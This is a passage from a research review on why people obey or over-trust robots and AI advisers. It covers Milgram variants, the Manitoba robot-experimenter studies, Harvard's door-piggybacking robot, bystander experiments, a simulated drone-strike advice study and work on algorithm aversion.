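| Experimenter called away, another "volunteer" only making suggestions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
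| Two experimenters who disagreed about whether to stop | 4 of 20 (20%) |

An experimenter lost much of his influence once he left. This makes it less likely that people at Georgia Tech were deferring to the researcher, who was away at the front door when they chose a route. It could also help explain why online participants, with no researcher near them, abandoned the robot so readily.

But a robot guide is more like the second "volunteer", an actor whom the experimenter had put in charge before leaving. Under that actor, 55% of people kept going, compared with 20% under one who had not been given authority (p ≈ 0.05). The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter had also let participants in the 20% group decide how strong the shocks would be. Still, the result suggests that a researcher can hand authority to someone else and then leave the room, which is roughly what the Georgia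 Tech team did when it introduced people to the robot.

The prestige of the place seems to have mattered less. Milgram moved one version from Yale University to a shabby office in industrial Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 at Yale. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). When Milgram ran the same version at Yale with different actors, 20 of 40 gave the maximum shock, so changing the actors made about as much difference as leaving the university. When Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, the experimenter's distance was among the eight factors that affected obedience, but the setting was not. What people think the research is for may matter more. Dolan (2024) reports in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* that people followed instructions more readily when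 they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science.

Researchers dispute whether Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, compare the volunteers to an audience member who releases a magician's guillotine, knowing that nobody will lose their head. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions showed that most of those who obeyed justified continuing by saying the learner was not really being harmed. But researchers writing in Scientific American reanalysed data from the original experiments and concluded that disbelief was not why people obeyed.

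Holland's version of the experiment suggests that believing the deception may not have made much difference to behaviour. Three quarters of the people in his standard condition said under careful questioning that they had not really believed it. He told another group beforehand that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels indicated, and this group obeyed about as often and looked just as anxious. An experimenter who did not know which group people were in could not tell the two groups apart. At Georgia Tech, too, people followed the robot whether or not they found the fire realistic, so volunteers' behaviour cannot show whether they think the danger is real.

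### A robot that would not let people stop

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba put a robot in the experimenter's place and tested whether it could pressure people to continue a very boring task. Two of the team, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

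Participants sat at a computer and renamed image files by hand, changing ".jpg" to ".png". They believed they were producing examples for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could stop whenever they felt they had provided enough. But the session lasted 80 minutes unless they insisted on leaving.

For as long as someone kept trying to stop, the experimenter used up to four prompts, each stronger than the last. The experimenter first asked for more data, then explained that there was not yet enough, then said that carrying on was essential, and finally said that the experiment required it.

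If the person still refused, the session ended. If they went back to work and tried to quit again later, the prompts started over.

The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot with a child-like voice, for the others. A hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers described the robot as highly advanced in artificial intelligence and said they were helping the engineering department test it.

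86% of people continued for the full 80 minutes with the human experimenter, compared with 46% with the robot. The smallest groups of nearly equal size that fit these percentages are 14 people with the human, of whom 12 continued, and 13 with the robot, of whom 6 continued. If those were the numbers, the difference was barely significant (p ≈ 0.046), and the true rate for the robot could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%.

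This is evidence against the idea that people obey because they are in a study, regardless of who is speaking. Both groups had volunteered for the same task at the same university and heard the same prompts, but the person kept far more of them working than the robot did. The study's authority was not enough to keep half of the robot's group from stopping, even though the task was harmless and they had already agreed to do it.

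The 46% who stayed are harder to interpret because the experiment had no group that worked without prompts or read them on a screen. Orne's volunteers did sums for hours with nobody giving them orders, so some of the people who renamed files for the robot might have kept going if a printed notice had told them to. The strongest prompt also appealed to the experiment's needs rather than the robot's wishes, so someone who gave in at that point might have done so because of the study, not the robot.

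Participants treated the robot as more than a notice, though. They argued with it, proposed compromises and tried to persuade it with logic. Many reminded it that they were free to leave, then went back to work. Unlike the many visitors to the Hertfordshire house who described being on "autopilot", people at Manitoba had thought of refusing before they complied.

Some participants who had continued said afterwards that the robot might have been broken. Cormier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual, and that they may come to see a person, rather than the robot, as the authority. Someone who thinks the robot is faulty but believes the researchers want the data has a reason to continue that does not depend on the robot's judgement.

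The researchers did not stage a failure, so these remarks are not evidence about the kind of witnessed failure that matters for the Georgia Tech fire. People made them after the session, and the published accounts do not say how many did. Participants lost only time by continuing and faced no danger that a competent robot could have helped them avoid, so the experiment tests obedience more directly than trust. This makes it useful here, since people who kept renaming files probably did not do so because they thought the robot knew a better way to rename them.

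In the later experiments reported in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) compared a human experimenter, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants again continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous people thought it was. If people obey a robot because they see a person behind it, they should have obeyed the openly remote-controlled robot more, but the researchers detected no such difference. Fallahi and colleagues found a similar result with household requests. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. This is only a correlation, and people who have just obeyed a robot may decide that it must have had authority.

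### Whose authority it is

"Authority" can mean at least three things in these experiments. People may defer to the robot itself because of its manner, appearance or supposed judgement. They may defer to it because an institution, such as a university or a building's owner, deployed it, and they assume that someone responsible has tested it. Or they may defer to the experimenter, whose instructions they agreed to follow when they joined the study.

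There is little evidence that the robot has much authority of its own. In a University of Toronto experiment with 32 people, a Pepper robot was either the experimenter and the only one participants dealt with, or a helper alongside a human experimenter. The tasks were simple, such as memorising a sequence of items, according to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. The robot was more persuasive as a helper. Shane Saunderson, who ran the experiment, said in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that an authority needs legitimacy, which usually comes from shared goals and trust. Another possible explanation is that the human experimenter's presence and evident approval made the helper more persuasive.

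Changing one part of the Georgia Tech experiment at a time could separate these sources of authority.

| Change | Robot's own standing | Institution's backing | Experimenter's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter says that following the robot is optional | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Experimenter disowns the robot and says nobody knows who left it there | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| A plain moving arrow, installed by the university, replaces the robot | Removed | Kept | Kept |
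| People meet an official robot outside any study | Kept | Kept | Removed |

The Georgia Tech experimenter who said the robot was broken did not withdraw the request to follow it. The version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which two experimenters disagreed suggests that contradicting the request itself could have a large effect.

The most informative version would combine disowning the robot with a detour. If deference to the experimenter is what hides the effect of a failure, the failure should matter once that deference is gone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people follow an endorsed robot with or without a detour, while 80% follow a disowned robot that made no mistake and 40% follow a disowned one that did. The detour then costs nothing in one case and 40 points in the other. By the same approximation used earlier, the number needed in each of the four groups is

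n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.40² ≈ 24.3

That rounds up to 25 people per group, or 100 in all, which is fewer than the Penn State team recruited.

Orne proposed a simpler check that can be done without smoke. Researchers would show people the hallway and the robot, explain the whole procedure without running it, and ask what they think the experiment is meant to show and what they would do. If most said that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot, demand characteristics could plausibly explain the result. This would not prove that demand characteristics caused it, since people can guess what an experimenter wants and still leave by the front door.

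### Deference outside the laboratory

People also defer to official devices in everyday life, usually with good reason. Orne and Holland point out that nobody inspects the brakes after a garage has repaired them, gives the pilot a medical examination before a flight, or analyses the pills a doctor prescribes. A working evacuation robot would be in an office because the building's owner had put it there, and people would expect someone to have tested it. An experiment that removed this backing would test a robot that few people will meet. Researchers therefore need to explain this borrowed authority too, because it can lead people to a blocked exit, as can faith in the robot itself.

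The experimenter's authority is different because volunteers have agreed to do more or less whatever they are asked, on the understanding that they won't be harmed. Orne and Holland give the example of an employer who asks a secretary to type a perfect letter, tear it up and type it again. They write that the secretary would probably quit after two or three rounds, but would do the same task willingly in an experiment. This suggests people would be less willing to tolerate a robot's repeated mistakes outside a study.

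But Orne and Holland add that the secretary would not much mind a one-off request with a suitable explanation. A fire is also a one-off, and a robot's official status explains why it is giving directions. People might therefore obey one strange instruction from such a robot even without an experimenter to please. Orne and Holland conclude that obedience needs to be studied in experiments that people do not recognise as experiments. For robots, that means placing one where people live or work and watching what those people do.

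## A robot at a locked dormitory door

In security, piggybacking means following someone through a locked door with that person's consent. For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot outside two student residences at Harvard University on several evenings in March 2016 and had it ask passers-by to let it in. The researchers had not recruited these people, who learned about the study only after deciding whether to let the robot in.

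The residents had reasons to refuse. They needed a swipe card to enter either building, and signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others follow them in. Less than a week earlier, Harvard students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. The university had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years.

### Cookies and a logo

A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its phrases. The robot asked "Hello! Would you let me in?" and added "Please!" if the person kept walking. It couldn't get through before the door closed, so someone had to hold the door open or press the wheelchair button. In a second version, the robot carried a box of cookies from a local shop under the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and also said it was making a delivery. In a third, the plain robot waited inside and asked people to let it out.

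The experiment covered 72 encounters with 108 people, 47 of them on their own and 61 in groups of two to five.

| Robot and request | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to come in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to come in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to go out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

For people on their own, the delivery disguise raised admissions by 57 percentage points (p < 0.001). In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) found a similar jump at a building in Ghent, Belgium, where staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured areas. A plain Pepper robot got in on 40% of its attempts with 20 people. When it came back at lunchtime as a pizza courier, staff let it in every time, in about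 a dozen encounters. The pizza also kept the robot's hands full, which gave people a practical reason to hold the door.

Appearance can therefore make a large difference to what people do for a robot, but looking official may not be the reason. The Harvard disguise combined a logo, a box of cookies and a spoken reason. Many people who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for. Almost everyone who met the delivery robot said it was delivering cookies, and nobody cited not knowing its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. The disguise may have worked mainly by explaining the request. Testing a plain robot that said it was making a delivery, and a silent one with the logo, would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of looking official.

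Without the disguise, many people may have been indifferent to the robot rather than suspicious of it. Only four of the ten people on their own let it out of the building, even though doing so would not let a stranger in. That rate was not significantly different from the 19% who let it in. Some said they saw no harm in leaving the robot alone.

Self-reported trust barely differed between the two versions in which the robot asked to come in. Individuals who met the plain robot at the entrance rated their trust in autonomous systems at 3.10 out of 5 on average, and those who met the delivery robot rated theirs at 3.06. The question was about autonomous systems in general, so a box of cookies would probably not change the answer much. Individuals whom the robot asked to let it out averaged much lower, at 1.80, but people declined the interview in six of the 11 encounters of that kind, so this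 average comes from very few answers. Across the whole experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), but they gave their ratings after deciding whether to help.

### Nobody to please

Most people who were alone helped the delivery robot, although no researcher had asked them to cooperate. People can therefore do what a robot asks, even against a posted rule, without deferring to an experimenter. Some passers-by may have guessed that the robot belonged to a university project, but they had not agreed to take part in anything. Whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously made no significant difference (p ≈ 0.46), which fits the earlier laboratory findings on robots that people believed were remote-controlled.

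Deference may still have mattered at Georgia Tech, where people had agreed to follow the robot. In a laboratory, the experimenter's authority could add to whatever makes people hold doors for delivery robots. In another test by Wolfert and colleagues, a robot gave four recruited participants a list of office chores, and all four plugged an unknown USB stick into a laptop. The researchers warn that the robot may have acted as a proxy for the experimenter.

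The Harvard robot also made no mistake before it asked for help. The experiment therefore shows how readily people help a robot they have no particular reason to doubt, but not whether seeing it fail would have changed their minds. A follow-up could have the delivery robot drive into a wall first. By the approximation used earlier, detecting a fall in admissions from 76% to 50% would take about 51 people in each group. Booth and colleagues ran short of residents who had not heard about the robot, so a test of that size would need several buildings.

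Booth and colleagues use a broad definition of overtrust that includes every successful entry. But people also let human strangers through locked doors. The paper cites a US government report on airport security in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Residents who held the door may have treated the robot much as they would a person carrying cookies, in which case the problem is lax security rather than special trust in robots.

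Few residents checked whether the robot was allowed in. In *Automaton we trust*, the Harvard engineering school's account of the project, Booth is troubled that only one person stopped to consider this. A member of one group asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

### People who thought of a bomb

In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. The robot got help in 13 of those 15 (87%), from seven of eight people on their own and six of seven groups, compared with 29 of the other 57 (51%). Thinking of a bomb evidently did not stop people from helping, and if anything they helped more often (p ≈ 0.08).

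The interviews probably exaggerate this pattern. The researchers asked people who had helped about their concerns or hesitations, but asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question encourages people to list their fears. Someone who walked past because the robot seemed pointless had less reason to mention a bomb, even if they had thought of one. In some of the 15 encounters, people mentioned a bomb only in the interview, so some of those who let the robot in, as happened in 13 of the encounters, may not have believed at the time that it was carrying one.

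Even those who thought of a bomb at the time may have considered it very unlikely. A bomb makes the loss L in the risk equation enormous, but a person who puts the probability p close enough to zero can still hold the door. The researchers did not ask how likely people thought a bomb was.

Booth and colleagues offer another explanation, diffusion of responsibility. Each residence always had a security guard on duty, and students may have assumed that someone else would notice the danger and deal with it, though no participant gave this as a reason.

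### Waiting for someone else to act

The idea comes from research on why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. In Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in three of eight groups. Of ten students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, one reported it.

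These figures show how much other people's presence can matter. If three students had each acted independently at the 75% rate, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%

instead of the 38% observed. But diffusion of responsibility is only one possible reason. Students could see the others sitting calmly and may have concluded that the smoke was harmless.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, removed that second influence by keeping people apart. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings, and one of them then sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others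 were.

Afterwards the students said they had known that others were listening but that this had made no difference to them. People can evidently be influenced by bystanders without realising it, so the Harvard residents' failure to mention such influence is only weak evidence against diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané did not measure how responsible the students felt either, but inferred a loss of responsibility from the slower response.

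At Harvard, groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time, compared with 19% for people on their own (p ≈ 0.01). Wolfert and colleagues noticed the same tendency in Ghent and also attributed it to diffusion of responsibility, without measuring it. Groups may have let the robot in more often partly because they need only one willing person to hold the door. If each person independently has a 19% chance of helping, a pair will let the robot in about 34% of the time and a group of four about 56% of the time. Most of the groups were pairs, so 71% is higher than this predicts. But only 16 people met the robot on their own, so their true rate could have been as high as 46%. At that rate, pairs would have let the robot in about 70% of the time even if neither person influenced the other.

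Groups also differed in ways that have little to do with responsibility. They often laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, and Booth and colleagues suggest that being with others reassured people or led them to suppress their doubts.

A more basic problem is that diffusion explains why people did nothing in the smoke and seizure experiments, whereas letting the robot in required someone to act. A student who assumed that the guard would deal with a suspicious robot had a reason not to report it, but could just as easily have walked past it as let it in. One resident did hand the problem to the guard, by shouting for him and running towards him. The guard, who knew about the study, let the resident and the robot in, and the researchers counted the resident as not having helped.

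The same difficulty applies to evacuations. Participants in the Georgia Tech fire had no bystanders with them. They could have assumed that the experimenter would deal with the fire, but that would be a reason to stay put rather than follow a robot to an unfamiliar door. In the Penn State simulation, people were less likely to follow the robot when a crowd ran the other way.

### Handing the decision to the robot

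Responsibility shift can occur without bystanders. Ullrich and colleagues suspect that people rely on a robot more when there is danger, and they link this to responsibility shift. When the possible outcome is worse, people face more blame and guilt, so they have a stronger wish to share them with the robot.

They present this as speculation, and the maze experiments are evidence against its premise, because higher stakes made people less forgiving of a failed robot. Sharing blame also helps most when someone else bears the loss. A visitor who throws away a friend's letters can say that the robot told them to, but someone who walks into a fire gains little by blaming the robot.

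Their own experiment instead examined how trust builds over time. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, shown in a video, and a dull car journey to check on the feeding. The robot worked until the fourth week and then failed on three days in a row. The cat died if the participant did not check during those days.

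Before the trip, the researchers showed people either good or bad customer reviews of the robot. They also showed them a video in which the robot either prepared the food properly or got it wrong. Both affected trust at first, but the video had a much larger effect.

| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | Before the trip | After one week | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the robot succeed | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
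| Saw the robot fail | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

A week of successful feeding removed most of the effect of the failed demonstration, and the effect of the reviews disappeared. Checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. Checking every other day would have been enough to save the cat, but 64 of the 110 participants' cats died. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews significantly affected the number of checks or deaths.

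Participants watched the robot fail in a demonstration, so the experiment shows that a witnessed failure can lose its influence when people later see the robot do well. That could matter for a robot that someone uses every day. It cannot explain the Georgia Tech result, because nothing happened between the detour and the alarm to restore the robot's reputation. The experiment also does not test responsibility shift, because the cat was imaginary and Ullrich and colleagues did not ask participants how responsible they felt for it.

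### Measuring felt responsibility

Other researchers have measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens, which is close to felt responsibility. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, young adults played a game alongside Cozmo, a small robot. They had to stop an inflating balloon before it burst, and they lost points for stopping it. In half the rounds Cozmo could stop the balloon too, and participants felt less agency in those rounds. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, link this loss to people seeing the robot as acting on purpose.

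In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that people rated their own control lower when an artificial partner was involved. But their sense of agency appeared stronger on an indirect measure, based on how close together in time people judge an action and its result to be. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that participants knew their partner, "Bobby", was only code, and concludes that their minds still distributed responsibility to the program. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the ratings support, since people can feel less in control of an outcome and still feel responsible for it.

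These experiments make responsibility shift more plausible by showing that a machine can weaken a person's sense of control when no other human is present. None of them tested whether people who feel less responsible are more likely to follow a robot's instructions. Studies of blame do not settle this either, because participants usually judge who was at fault after something has gone wrong. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when the researchers described the robot as autonomous. Someone who blames a robot afterwards may have followed it for reasons other than feeling less responsible.

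Seeing a robot fail also makes it harder to predict how the chance to shift responsibility onto it will affect people's willingness to follow. People who follow a robot with a good record can say that they had no way of knowing it would be wrong. That excuse is weaker if they have just watched it circle the wrong room twice, so a wish to avoid blame should make them less willing to follow. But a visibly faulty robot may also be easier to blame.

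Researchers could test whether responsibility shift keeps people following a failed robot by asking them how responsible they feel for their choice of exit right after they choose, before they learn whether it was safe. The study would need to compare a robot with a plain moving sign, each with and without an earlier failure. If responsibility shift is at work, people who follow the failed robot should feel less responsible than those who follow the failed sign.

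## Robot advice in a simulated drone mission

At Georgia Tech, people who followed the robot despite recognising its mistake often said that it knew more than they did. An evacuation doesn't test that explanation well, because nobody records which way each person would have gone without the robot. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people give their own answer before hearing the robot's.

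### An answer before the advice

Participants directed an armed drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemy fighters or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. The robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered and rated their confidence again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

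The robot's advice did not depend on the pictures. The robot disagreed with the participant on half of the trials, whether the participant was right or wrong. Participants did not know this. The robot had told them that it could process such images, that it made mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs.

The first experiment used 135 students. A life-sized humanoid robot was in the room with 66 of them during the task, and the other 69 saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second used 423 adults online and three virtual robots: the humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, and an identical box that explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only as text.

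| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Made a missile decision contrary to their first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's announcement, *Study*, describes a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but only on the half of the trials where the robot disagreed. On the other half, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over the whole mission fell by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

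People did not give up right and wrong answers equally readily. Let x be the share of disagreement trials in the first experiment on which people abandoned a right answer, and y the share on which they abandoned a wrong one. If they were as accurate on these trials as on the rest, then

x + y = 0.583 and 0.721 − x + y = 0.538

so x ≈ 0.383 and y ≈ 0.200. People therefore gave up about 53% of their right answers (0.383 / 0.721) and 72% of their wrong ones (0.200 / 0.279). They still had some sense of what they had seen. The same sum for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, the opposite pattern, although Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model found that people held on to right answers more often there too. Both can be true only if people were more accurate than 65% on the trials where the robot disagreed.

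People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who kept it after the robot disagreed became 8 to 9 points less confident. People who switched had been less confident beforehand, at about 50 points, than those who kept theirs despite the robot's disagreement, at about 66. Switching did little to raise their confidence, which stayed at about 48 in the first experiment and rose from 50 to 54 in the second.

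### Information or pressure

The design separates deference to a robot's information from several other reasons for going along with it. People had already committed to an answer, so a change of mind can be counted. They were not walking behind a robot they had agreed to follow. They answered a second time whether or not the robot agreed, so being asked again cannot by itself explain why they switched.

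People changed their answers nearly as often when they disagreed with the box that only displayed text (65.1% of disagreements) as with the humanoid (67.9%) or the talking box (68.9%). This counts against social pressure as an explanation, even though the talking robots thanked people who changed their answers and repeated their objections to those who did not. Having the humanoid in the room made no detectable difference either. Physical presence may matter more when a robot gives a strange order, as in Bainbridge's experiment with the books, than when it offers an opinion on a question of fact.

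In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more often they switched. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so deferring to the robot may have raised them. A stronger test would vary the belief, for example by telling half of the participants that the robot does no better at this task than an average person.

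Given what they believed, switching was reasonable. Suppose a person is right with probability a and the robot, judging independently, with probability b. When they disagree, the odds that the robot is the one who is right are

b(1 − a) : a(1 − b)

which favour the robot whenever b is greater than a. The participants' mistake was to think that b was high.

It would have been difficult for people to work out from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. Even a perfect robot would disagree with people whenever they were wrong. Over 12 trials, it would disagree six or more times with about 9% of people who are right 72% of the time, and with about 21% of those who are right 65% of the time. Participants didn't know their own accuracy, so six disagreements gave them little reason to blame the robot instead of themselves.

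The task also favoured the robot. Holbrook and colleagues chose images that would leave people unsure, and one would expect a machine to be good at remembering which symbol went with which picture. Soldiers may defer less on other kinds of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly.

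Participants said they took the task seriously, and their behaviour supports this, since they were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. But the missiles were simulated and participants lost nothing by firing wrongly, so the experiments cannot show how often people would defer to a robot if a wrong answer would kill someone.

### Warnings and witnessed errors

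The participants knew that the robot could make mistakes but never saw it make one. People cannot learn from a general warning how often a machine errs or on which cases. Even a stronger warning may do little. *Interacting with fallible AI* compared people who were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice with people who received only information about the AI. The instruction improved performance in one of four experiments.

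Seeing a machine's errors can have a much larger effect. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In four of the studies, people who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the actual results were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The model was more accurate than the human in every study, and 610 of the 741 people who saw both perform saw the model do better.

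Before they saw any results, people were more confident in the model than in the human, much as Holbrook and colleagues' participants rated the robot above themselves. They also expected far too much of the model. When people ranked the 50 US states by number of airline passengers, those with no experience of the model thought it would place about 30 states exactly, but it placed six. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified, though people were wrong to turn to a less accurate forecaster.

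Later work suggests that people may not be especially unforgiving of machines. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can recognise. These errors put participants off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, and participants avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that did. Circling the wrong room twice is a blatant mistake for a guide, so this result fits the virtual office, where most people abandoned the robot, better than the building, where nobody did.

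Whether humans or machines normally do a job also affects how people judge a machine's errors. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants read about an admissions officer or an algorithm that had missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. When humans normally did the job, participants judged the algorithm's error more harshly than the officer's (5.01 against 4.23 on a six-point scale). When algorithms normally did it, the gap was smaller (4.91 against 4.60). Participants did not have to rely on the officer or the algorithm afterwards.

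People do not always abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew one, three or five out of ten diagrams incorrectly. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Going from one error to five lowered the average bid by 6 cents, although it lowered the expected reward by 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids low.

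### Feedback and confidence

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested directly whether people need to be shown a machine's errors. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. As in the drone mission, they gave their own answer first and knew that the adviser might be wrong. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with every student.

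| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Four wrong answers reduced the adviser's influence only if students had seen that the answers were wrong. When students weren't shown the correct answers, an adviser that had been right every time and one that had been wrong every time were about equally persuasive (the 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance). In the experiment with unsure students and no feedback, students reported that the unhelpful adviser made more errors, but they took its advice as often as the helpful adviser's.

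Confidence had a separate effect. After seeing the adviser make four errors, 61% of students still gave way on a question they were unsure about, but only 21% did so on one they were sure about. Confidence may not explain the whole difference, because the figures come from different experiments and the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on the questions students were sure about.

The two patterns are therefore compatible. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were unsure of their answers and received no feedback. Under those conditions, Jones and colleagues found that people followed a consistently wrong adviser about nine times out of ten. By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every forecast. They also found that people who would earn a bonus for a roughly correct forecast were more confident in their own ability, and less likely to choose the model,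 than people whose forecasts had to be more exact.

Jones and colleagues' last experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. An AI that had been right four times persuaded 90% of people on the final question, and one that had been right twice persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People trusted the AI more than a human at first, but they also lost more trust in it when it made errors.

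People who know a subject well can sometimes recognise bad advice without being told it is wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones before anyone told them which were which. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, trust fell most when pharmacists had correctly accepted a drug and the AI then raised a false alarm. Like the drone robot, the AI contradicted a decision people had already made, but the pharmacists had the expertise to recognise its mistake.

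A strong opinion may have the same effect as expertise. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants sometimes barely changed their estimate when AI advice contradicted something they were nearly certain of. After this happened, they adjusted their estimate on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. This is only suggestive, because people who rarely take advice account for more of these cases.

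### Errors on a different task

In nearly all of this research, the machine made mistakes on the same kind of task that people then had to rely on it for. A forecasting model made bad forecasts, and an adviser on reasoning questions answered them wrongly. Anthis and colleagues came closest to varying this, by placing the tool's errors on either simple or complex diagrams. The diagram's complexity made no significant difference to the bids, but drawing simple diagrams and complex ones is still much the same task.

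At Georgia Tech, people got clear feedback on the robot's route to the meeting room, but they got none on whether it knew the exits until after they had chosen a direction. If they treated the two as separate, they were in much the same position as Holbrook and colleagues' participants, relying on a machine whose relevant knowledge they had never seen tested. Most people in the virtual office apparently did not treat the two as separate.

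The drone simulation could show when people stop deferring to a robot. One group would watch the robot misidentify a target in a practice round and be shown the right answer, and another would watch it get lost on the way to the simulator. If only the misidentified target made people stop deferring, they would be judging the robot's knowledge separately for each task. If getting lost had the same effect, people's belief that the robot knows more than they do would be easier to weaken than the Georgia Tech result suggests, and something else about the building in that study would have to explain why everyone followed the robot.
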